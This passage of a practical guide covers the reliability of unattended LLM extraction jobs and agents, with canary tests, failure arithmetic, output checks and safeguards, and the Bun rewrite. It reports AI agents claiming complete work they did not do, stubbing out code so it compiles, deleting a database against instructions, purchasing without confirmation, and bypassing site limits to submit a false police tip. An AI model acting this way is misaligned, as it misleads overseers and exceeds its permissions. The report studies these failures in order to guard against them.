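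| Every month, and after any announced change | The full labelled test | A smaller drop in accuracy |

The 50 abstracts should go through the same code as the real ones, with the same instructions and settings, so that they are hard for a host to single out. The group should write its own multiple-choice questions, because a relay could recognise published ones. At the prices in the October relay test, 250 such requests a night would cost less than $20 a year. For the baseline, the group can collect 1,000 replies to each question over several days, just after the model has passed the labelled test.

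*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an even cheaper way to detect small changes, using prompts on which a model's top two candidates for the first token are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but on these prompts a tiny change in the model can alter the result. To find them, the developer sends random prompts three times each and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. After that, the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

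It has two drawbacks for the research group. Many current models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Harmless changes, such as a new type of chip, can also set off an alarm, so the group should test accuracy before deciding whether to change provider.

At the usual 5% threshold, a nightly test of an unchanged endpoint would produce about 18 false alarms a year. The group could use a 1% threshold and, after any alarm, immediately send another 250 questions. This would mean about four unnecessary repeats a year, but two false alarms in a row should happen less than once in 20 years. That estimate assumes the two results are independent. An error in the baseline would affect both, so the baseline has to be accurate.

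The labelled abstracts need a threshold too. Suppose the group picks 50 that the model almost always gets right, with a 0.5% chance of error on each. An alarm set to go off at three or more errors would give a false alarm about once every 16 months. If the error rate on these abstracts jumped to 10%, the alarm would have an 89% chance of going off on the first night. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be 8%, so the group also needs the larger monthly test.

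Baselines can go out of date even when everyone is honest. Zhang, Zhang and Liu repeated their test of Gemini 3 Flash on four dates through a channel they trusted, and the accuracy gap between high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 points. Each date had only 28 to 50 pairs, so chance could explain much of the variation, but the variation is still a good reason to test the trusted reference every week. If the reference and the host change together, the model's maker has probably changed something. If only the host changes, the group should ask the host what changed.

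After a confirmed alarm, the group should keep that night's records out of the database and look first for changes of its own, such as an edited prompt or an updated library. It can then check the logs for a new model name, host or backend fingerprint, and read the provider's changelog and status page. If it finds no cause, it should run the full labelled test. If accuracy has held up, the group can release the records and write to the provider. If accuracy has fallen, the group should switch to its tested second model and redo every record since the last clean canary, which means about 2,000 records if the canary runs nightly and up to 14,000 if it runs weekly.

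The group should save a new baseline only after the endpoint passes the labelled test. If a program replaced the baseline every night, it would compare each night's results only with the previous night's and could miss a slow decline.

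## Why unattended jobs need higher reliability

Even a well-designed canary test may take a night or more to reveal a fault that a person reading the output would notice at once. Suppose a researcher pastes an abstract into a chat tool and asks how many people took part in the study. The model answers 120, but the researcher can see 210 in the abstract, so they point to the sentence and ask again. If the model misreads several abstracts in a row, they stop using it and type in the numbers themselves. When the same model makes the same mistake in the nightly job, 120 goes into the database because nobody is reading the output.

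If the model misreads 5% of abstracts and the researcher catches nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of the final answers are wrong. A background job has no one to correct its errors, so it needs a model that makes a tenth as many to get the same result. People who have used a model happily for months can easily miss this, because they remember the results after their own corrections.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They think coding assistants are widely used despite making many mistakes because people review the output. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

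Having a user present is not always enough. If 5% of results contain errors, a reviewer who catches only half of them still leaves errors in 2.5%. The user also has to see an action before it happens. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither product's users had a chance to step in.

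### Twenty steps and 2,000 records

Suppose the group replaces its simple job with an agent that takes 20 steps for each abstract, such as finding the full paper, looking up the trial's registration, comparing the participant counts and searching for earlier reports of the same trial. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. All 20 steps would then succeed about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 98% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

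| Success rate per step | All 5 steps succeed | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

If the agent processes 2,000 abstracts a night and gets each step right 99% of the time, it would make at least one mistake on about 364 of them. At 99.9% per step, that number would fall to about 40. The agent would need 99.95% per step to complete 99% of the abstracts without a mistake. A user watching it at 99% per step would have to correct it about once every five abstracts, which most people would tolerate.

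The original one-step job has a similar problem because it handles so many records. At 99.5% accuracy per record, it writes about ten wrong records a night, or 300 in 30 days. Spot-checking can easily miss them, since someone who checks 50 random records from the month has a 78% chance of seeing no errors.

Whether 300 wrong records matter depends on how the data is used. They would hardly affect a count of the trials each country runs, but a researcher combining the results of eight trials to estimate a drug's benefit could reach the wrong answer because of one bad record.

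### Errors with a shared cause

The errors average ten a night whether or not they are independent, but independence affects how they are spread over the month. If they are independent, nearly every night will have between 4 and 17. The same monthly total could also come from 29 nights with no errors and one with 300 wrong records, perhaps because of a bad prompt edit or a fault in the provider's servers. The single bad night is easier to deal with because its 15% error rate would almost certainly set off the canary alarm, and the group could rerun that night's abstracts.

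Errors are harder to notice when they cluster by subject. If 20 crossover trials, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, arrive each night and the model miscounts the participants in half of them, those trials alone account for the ten errors. As with blocked abstracts, the overall figure doesn't show how badly one kind of study is affected.

Shared causes also limit how much the group gains by repeating a request. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the group asks three times and keeps the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most about 0.7% of the time. If the errors instead come from abstracts with ambiguous sentences that the model misreads every time, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and the group has paid three times as much.

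For a task with many steps, however, shared causes usually raise the chance of complete success. Suppose the agent fails a step only when it has misunderstood the abstract, and a misunderstanding spoils all 20 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, so does the whole task. If instead no abstract ever has more than one failed step, the 20 failure rates of 1% add up and the task succeeds 80% of the time. Any other pattern gives a result between these two, so the 82% from multiplying the steps' success rates is close to the worst case.

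This range assumes that the developer measured the 99% within complete tasks. A step can be harder when it follows 15 others, because the model must read a long history of earlier results. A developer who tests each step alone on short, tidy inputs may overestimate its success rate.

Real agents' successes and failures cluster strongly by task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes an agent using GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had an even chance of success on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

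### Recovery between steps

An agent can often notice a failed step and try again, but multiplying the per-step success rates also counts every failure as final. If each step fails 1% of the time and the agent repairs four in five failures before continuing, the effective failure rate is 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 82% to 96%.

Tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that current agents recover very well from tool faults such as timeouts. Each tool call in those tests had a 20% chance of a fault, so an agent that gave up at the first fault would have finished only 11% of tasks that needed ten calls.

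A timeout is easy to recover from because it produces an error message. If the agent reads 210 as 120, no error message appears, and later steps may use the wrong number. The agent might catch the mistake by comparing the count with the trial's registration, but not by rereading its own notes, which also contain 120. The group should therefore count an error as recoverable only if a later step could reveal it.

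### Rapid progress on long tasks

Agents have become much better at long tasks, which suggests that they now make fewer serious mistakes, recover from more of them, or both. METR measures this progress with a time horizon. METR records how long human experts take on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

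GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum posts in *tdko's shortform*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that sort of forecast "much too conservative".

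The tasks have since become too easy to measure the strongest models well. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities were still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

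A background job needs a much higher success rate than 50% or even 80%. For GPT-5, moving from 50% to 80% reduced the horizon by a factor of more than five. METR's curve can give a rough idea of what happens at 99%. It assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of the task length rises. If T is the task length and T50 is the 50% horizon, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(T50 / T)

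GPT-5's two horizons, 137 and 25 minutes, give b ≈ 0.81. With p = 0.99, the task length is then about half a minute.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Half a minute is therefore only a rough guess. The result also suggests that if a developer splits a 30-minute task into pieces of a few minutes, each piece may be nearly as likely to fail as the original.

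METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. A commenter on the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* observed that the two trends had recently diverged after years of moving together, but with so few long tasks, this could easily be noise. The post estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. If the 99% horizon grew that fast too, it would have risen from half a minute in August 2025 to five minutes by August 2026, about as long as a person needs to fill in a record from an abstract. That would be a large gain for jobs like the group's, although METR's tasks are in software rather than medicine.

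An agent's time horizon describes how difficult a task it can handle, not how long it can safely run alone. METR notes that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, the nightly job is a five-minute task done 2,000 times. A model that can finish a 16-hour programming project half the time may still misread ten abstracts a night. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

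### Whether consistency has kept up

Researchers began measuring repeated success separately from average success in 2024, when τ-bench introduced pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs or in none, and compares the same tasks before and after a change. This comparison can reveal that an agent now solves more tasks in some runs but fewer in every run. Such a change helps a user who is watching the agent but makes a background job less reliable.

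The longest comparison, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and combined measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially while the reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

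These results need some care, because the consistency measure deliberately ignores whether the agent is any good. For a task with success rate p, it is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves gets a consistency score of 1, and so does a task that it always fails. If a new model raises the agent's successes on a task from none in five attempts to four in five, the consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the new model. The number of failures can therefore drop sharply while the consistency score stays flat, and for the nightly job the number of failures matters more.

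Some other parts of reliability have improved. Newer models broke the rules of their tasks much less often, and calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably. But good calibration doesn't necessarily help the group find errors. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every record and gets 95% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which 5% are wrong. To send doubtful records to a person, the group needs discrimination, which means the model assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse.

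On this evidence, consistency rose more slowly than accuracy until at least the middle of 2026. The newest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now several releases old, but Claude Opus 5's uneven results in the later test by Li, Ko and colleagues suggest that the gap had not closed.

### Unfinished work reported as complete

A person who hands over a long task usually relies on the agent's final message to know whether it is finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far that message can be trusted. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws or to check a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, so every task was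 feasible. They then compared each agent's final message with the record of which files it had opened.

The researchers planted defects in the files and tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
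|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the work was incomplete. A user who is falsely told that the review was complete has no reason to look again.

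The rates would probably be lower on easier work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, since simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the reports. More capable models did not report more honestly in either of the two model families where the researchers tested this. Agents required to delegate work to subagents covered more files, but they still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete.

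Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If a model is graded during training only on its final report, a convincing false claim of completion may earn as much reward as real completion, and an honest admission less than either. Their experiment did not test this explanation. OpenAI has blamed similar grading for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. OpenAI's training may have helped with impossible tasks but not much with tedious ones.

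An agent can also make a false report after its checks pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in agents' reports, and 69.3% of them overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent had to replace a text box with a drop-down list. The program built correctly and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text boxes. In another, the agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that the work was complete, but in some cases the code stopped before it created the indexes.

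*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measures false completion by comparing an agent's reports with the state of the task as the surrounding software records it. The nightly job already follows this principle by counting its records at the end. If the group instead gave an agent the whole folder and asked it to process everything, the agent might skip 300 abstracts and report that it had finished. A person watching the database would see only 1,700 new rows, but an unattended program that relied on the agent's message at 3 a.m. would record the run as successful.

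### The cost of finding out late

Errors in an unattended job can continue until somebody notices them, which can take months even at a company that builds the models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

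Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a drawback of the persistence that helps agents recover from faults. Users want an agent to try another route after a timeout, but doing so after reaching a paywall may break a rule. A user who is watching can tell the agent which obstacles to respect, but in an unattended job the agent has to work that out by itself.

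The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anyone watching would have seen at once that this was a bad example task.

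The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent weeks on it or contacted the victim's family. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

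For the research group, the harm from a fault grows with every night it goes unnoticed. Suppose a change in the harness raises the number of wrong records from 10 to 60 a night. The group will have 60 records to correct if somebody notices the next morning, but 4,860 if it takes 81 nights. It can rerun those abstracts in a day or two, but researchers may already have copied some of the wrong counts into published reviews, which will stay wrong after the database is corrected.

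## Limiting the damage from wrong outputs

The research group cannot prevent every misreading of an abstract by its model, but it can stop most of the wrong records from reaching researchers and make the rest easy to remove. Nearly all of this protection comes from ordinary code around the model.

### A narrow task

The group should ask the model only for what requires reading. Each abstract arrives with its date, journal and identification number as labelled data, so a program can copy them. A program can also find a trial's registration number, which has a fixed format, and remove duplicate abstracts. These steps give the same result every time, and the group can test them like any other code.

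Developers often rely on the model for steps that the program could do itself. The planning tool babyAGI, for example, used a model to keep a task list in order during updates, but the model often rearranged it. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), who describe this case in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, recommend that the program keep track of the list instead.

The program should also check what it sends to the model. Another application in the same study treated scanned documents as empty files because it never checked whether they contained readable text. In the nightly job, a 12-word abstract is probably a download error, and a model that has to fill in a record from it may invent the contents.

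Models are more likely to produce valid records when the records are short. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on extracting JSON records of various sizes from PDF documents. The form was valid in 90% of the records for sports results, which had 12 fields, but in none of those for company financial reports, which had 369. Long lists also led to invalid records. Records for research papers had only 16 fields, but some listed more than 100 references, and just 39% were valid. The models were from 2025, and newer ones should manage longer records. Still, if a group wants 60 facts from each paper, it is worth testing whether several smaller requests work better than one.

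### Why a valid record can be false

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, developers can make Claude's replies follow a schema, a formal description of a record's fields and the type of value each one can hold. The usual method is constrained decoding, which sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If A is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token t gets the new probability:

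P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P(a) over all tokens a in A)

Because 120 and 210 are both whole numbers, the schema does nothing to make the right participant count more likely.

A badly designed schema can create errors. Suppose an abstract gives no participant count, and the model assigns 90% probability to "null" (the JSON word for an empty value), 6% to a number starting with 1, and 4% to a number starting with 2. If the schema allows only whole numbers, the model can't output "null", so it always invents a count, which starts with 1 in 60% of cases and with 2 in the other 40%. The schema should allow "null" wherever an abstract might lack the information. It should also require every field to appear, so that the group can tell an empty value from a field the model left out.

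Output can match a schema and still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* compares tool calls with and without an enforced schema. The Llama and Mistral models tested produced valid calls every time even without enforcement, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract records from text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model, produced a valid record 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the answer key and only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the key had "American", and the models ran with little or no reasoning. The research group should therefore expect far fewer errors, but a schema check would miss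 those too.

Singh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which strict formats made models reason less well. The group can reduce this risk by putting an "evidence" field before the participant count and asking for the sentence that contains the number. The model then has to find the sentence before it gives a count, and the job's code can check that the count matches the sentence.

### Checks on the content

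Each of the following checks takes a few lines of code and needs no model.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence sentence appears in the abstract | Invented evidence | A real sentence about a different trial |
| The count appears in the evidence sentence | 120 instead of 210 | The 198 people who finished instead of the 210 who enrolled, if the sentence gives both |
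| The treatment groups add up to the total | A wrong digit in one group | Any error where the abstract gives only a total |
| The count matches the trial's registration | Many misreadings | A misreading that gives the planned number, when fewer people took part |
| A study marked as randomised has a form of "random" in its abstract | A guess with no support | A survey of "a random sample" of patients |

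These comparisons should ignore differences in formatting, or they will flag "1,200" and "1200" as a mismatch. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which exact matching produced ten false alarms over details such as the full stop in "TechCorp Inc.", alongside 13 real errors.

### The morning's review

Suppose these checks catch 80% of wrong records. Of the ten wrong records that the model writes each night, as calculated earlier, the checks stop eight and let two through. Suppose they also flag 2% of the 1,990 correct records, which is about 40. With N records, an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the number to review is:

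N × [e × c + (1 − e) × f] = 2,000 × [0.004 + 0.0199] ≈ 48

Somebody has to check 48 records every morning, 40 of which are fine. At five minutes each, this takes four hours, compared with 167 hours for all 2,000. If the screen shows the abstract with the evidence sentence highlighted, each record might take two minutes and the whole queue just over an hour and a half.

The workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Reducing it from 2% to 0.5% would shorten the queue from 48 records to 18. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would prevent one more error a night and add only one record to the queue.

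A more accurate model would hardly shorten the review queue. If it made two errors a night instead of ten, the checks would still flag about 42 records, and only one or two of them would be wrong. A reviewer who has approved 30 correct records in a row may stop reading closely. With ten errors a night, a reviewer who missed two of the eight that the checks flagged would double the number reaching the database, from two to four.

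The group also has to plan for days when nobody has time to review every flagged record. If the reviewer has only two hours a day and needs five minutes per record, 24 records are left in the queue each day, which adds up to 720 after a month. The job should keep these records in a separate table, with the reason for each flag, and leave them out of normal searches. As with blocked abstracts, the missing records may be concentrated in certain kinds of study, so the search page should show how many matching records are on hold.

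The reviewer should also read a few records that passed every check. With two errors among 1,952 records, a nightly sample of 20 would include one only about every seven weeks. The sample is more useful for catching new faults. If a change in the model made 10% of the unflagged records wrong, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one error on the first night.

### A second model as checker

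One way to catch more errors is to have a second model read each abstract and hold every record on which the two disagree. If the second model misread 0.5% of abstracts, and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would misread one of the ten problem abstracts only about once every 20 nights, so nearly every error would show up as a disagreement.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

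A majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

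These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so the research group also needs to know how often that happens. Suppose the second model misreads half of the ten problem abstracts and gives the same wrong number in 87% of those cases. About four of the ten errors would then pass as agreements, and the other six would be flagged. But the simple checks leave only two errors, and these are likely to be the hard ones, such as abstracts with an ambiguous sentence. If the second model misreads both in the same way, it catches nothing and adds cost and false alarms. The group should therefore measure how many errors the second model catches after the simple checks have run.

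Giving the checker different information is likely to help more than just using a different model. The second model could read the full paper or the trial's registration, which may not have the same ambiguity. It should also give its own count before seeing the first model's, as the people who label the test abstracts do.

### Writes that can run twice

An unattended job will sometimes repeat its work. Suppose it crashes after saving 1,200 records, and the server restarts it. If the job only adds rows, the database will contain 1,200 duplicates. A network fault can also duplicate a single row if the database saves it but the confirmation gets lost, so the job tries again.

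The group makes repeated writes harmless by giving every record a key and setting the database to reject a second record with the same key. Engineers call such writes idempotent, meaning that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. The key has to be specific enough to tell records apart. Shao and colleagues found an application that identified documents by their topic labels, so adding a document could erase an earlier one on the same topics. The nightly job's key could combine the abstract's identification number with a version number for the model and instructions. A restart would then add no duplicates, and the database would keep a new model's record alongside the old one.

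A language model may give a different answer on a second run, so the job should save each raw reply as soon as it arrives and use the saved replies after a restart instead of calling the model again. People's corrections should go in separate rows that the job cannot change. Otherwise, a rerun could overwrite a correction with the original mistake.

This arrangement also lets the group undo a faulty overnight run. Every row includes the number of the run that produced it, and researchers see only the approved version of each record. If Tuesday's run turns out to be faulty, the group withdraws that run's rows, and any earlier versions reappear. The group should practise this before it has to do it urgently.

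The group can't correct data that has left the database. If the job emails researchers about new trials, the emails should wait until someone has finished the morning's review. A log of downloads would let the group warn people who downloaded a wrong count.

### Limits on a job that goes wrong

The remaining safeguards limit how much harm a fault can do before somebody notices. None of them can show whether a particular record is true.

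| Safeguard | A setting for the nightly job | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retry limit | Three attempts after a timeout, two after a failed check | A wrong record that arrives normally |
| Saved progress | Store every reply on arrival | Bad replies that the job stored before the crash |
| Circuit breaker | Stop if 15 records in a block of 200 fail the checks | Errors that pass the checks |
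| Spending cap | Three times the cost of a normal night | Wrong records, which cost as much as correct ones |
| Restricted permissions | Add rows to one table and do nothing else | A false value in a permitted row |

Retries at different layers can multiply. If the client library, the job and the gateway each try three times, one abstract can cause 27 requests, so the group should allow retries in only one place.

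Retrying after a failed check can weaken the check. Suppose the model misreads an abstract on every attempt, in a slightly different way each time, and each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing. If the job makes up to three attempts and keeps the first answer that passes, the chance of storing a wrong record rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The check then stops only about half of these errors instead of 80%.

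A retry makes more sense when the program can check whether the repair worked. A database, for example, will reject a query that still has a syntax error. Shao and colleagues tested DB-GPT, which turns questions into database queries, on 1,534 questions and found syntax errors in 24% of its queries. Simple rules, or a second request that included the error message, could fix 26.9% of those.

When a job resumes from saved progress, it should first check that the model and prompt haven't changed. Otherwise, if a job crashes after 1,200 of 2,000 records and someone edits the prompt to fix the crash, the last 800 records will come from a different prompt but have the same version number as the first 1,200.

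A circuit breaker is an automatic stop after repeated failures. Shao and colleagues describe a tool that needed one, Godmode-GPT, which began rerunning failed commands after three or four rounds of conversation. A similar tool, LocalAGI, kept refining the same plan until the user shut down the whole application. A limit on the number of steps would guard against this.

The nightly job needs a breaker that responds to failed checks as well as error codes. With 48 flags a night, a block of 200 records normally has about five. A breaker that trips at 15 flags in a block would stop a healthy job less than once every two years. If a fault raised the flag rate to 10%, the breaker would have about a 90% chance of stopping the job within the first 200 records. The group should also investigate any night with no flags, because the checks have probably stopped working.

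A nightly spending cap is better than a monthly one. With a monthly cap, a runaway job could use up the whole allowance in one night and then stay off until the month ended. Requests already in progress still cost money after the job reaches its cap, so the cap should be a little lower than what the group can afford.

The database should enforce the permissions, since a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. This also limits the damage if an abstract contains text written to manipulate the model.

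### What developers do

Developers of working systems mostly rely on short tasks and human checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 developers between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use, and often from far fewer because every question was optional.

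| Practice | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | 31 survey responses |
| Developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no benchmark set of its own | 75% | 20 interviews |

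Every interviewed team that used a model to judge output also had people review it. Two teams sent low-scoring answers to experts and checked a random sample of the others, much as the research group would. Teams also often limited what agents could do. One team's agent could investigate faults in live systems and write reports for engineers but couldn't change anything. Other teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where rules checked the changes before they reached the live system.

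The survey is less informative about jobs like the research group's because only about 5 of 67 systems mainly served other software instead of people. The researchers also recruited through their own networks and through events at Berkeley and elsewhere. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so teams may now allow more steps. But 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work while nobody waited for an answer, and some processed requests overnight, so background work was already common.

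In an earlier study, Shao and colleagues examined code instead of asking developers about it. They selected the May 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with a searchable store of documents. After reading more than 3,000 problem reports and testing the applications, they identified 546 defects. They found more than three types of defect in 77 of the applications. About a quarter of the applications could not reliably handle the format of the model's output, and 10% could crash because of poor error handling.

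Constrained decoding has since made format errors much easier to avoid, but it doesn't fix faulty error handling, which is in the developer's own code. A survey would probably miss many of these defects, since developers can't report problems they haven't noticed.

### How Bun moved to Rust

With strong enough checks, developers can delegate far more than ten steps. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

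Sumner spent three hours writing a translation guide with Claude, then started with a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Rust's compiler checks much more than a JSON schema does. For example, it normally rejects code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes in the old version. Fixing these errors was also the part of the rewrite closest to an unattended job. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents worked on them from midnight until 11:30 a.m., while the team got some sleep.

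Bun's own tests were the most important check. They were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so the same tests could run on both the old and the new. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner had confirmed that the tests were really running, he merged the new version.

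That precaution was sensible, because an agent can pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted them, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to prevent this. The agents also interfered with each other's work. One ran a command that set aside unfinished changes in a folder they all shared, and another discarded changes. Some tests used so much memory and processing power that Sumner set limits in the operating system, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days.

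By July, people had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which the team fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and updated a list of files. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust ran it only in test builds and left it out of the finished program, so the fault was easy to miss. The reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code. They worked in separate conversations, so they didn't see the writer's justifications for its code, but they could still miss the same kinds of faults.

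In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be sufficient for a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig and has an interest in the dispute, but the question is fair, because passing the tests shows only that the new version works in the cases they cover. However, the translation had to match the old program, not to be free of bugs, and Rust's compiler could catch many of the memory errors that the tests had missed.

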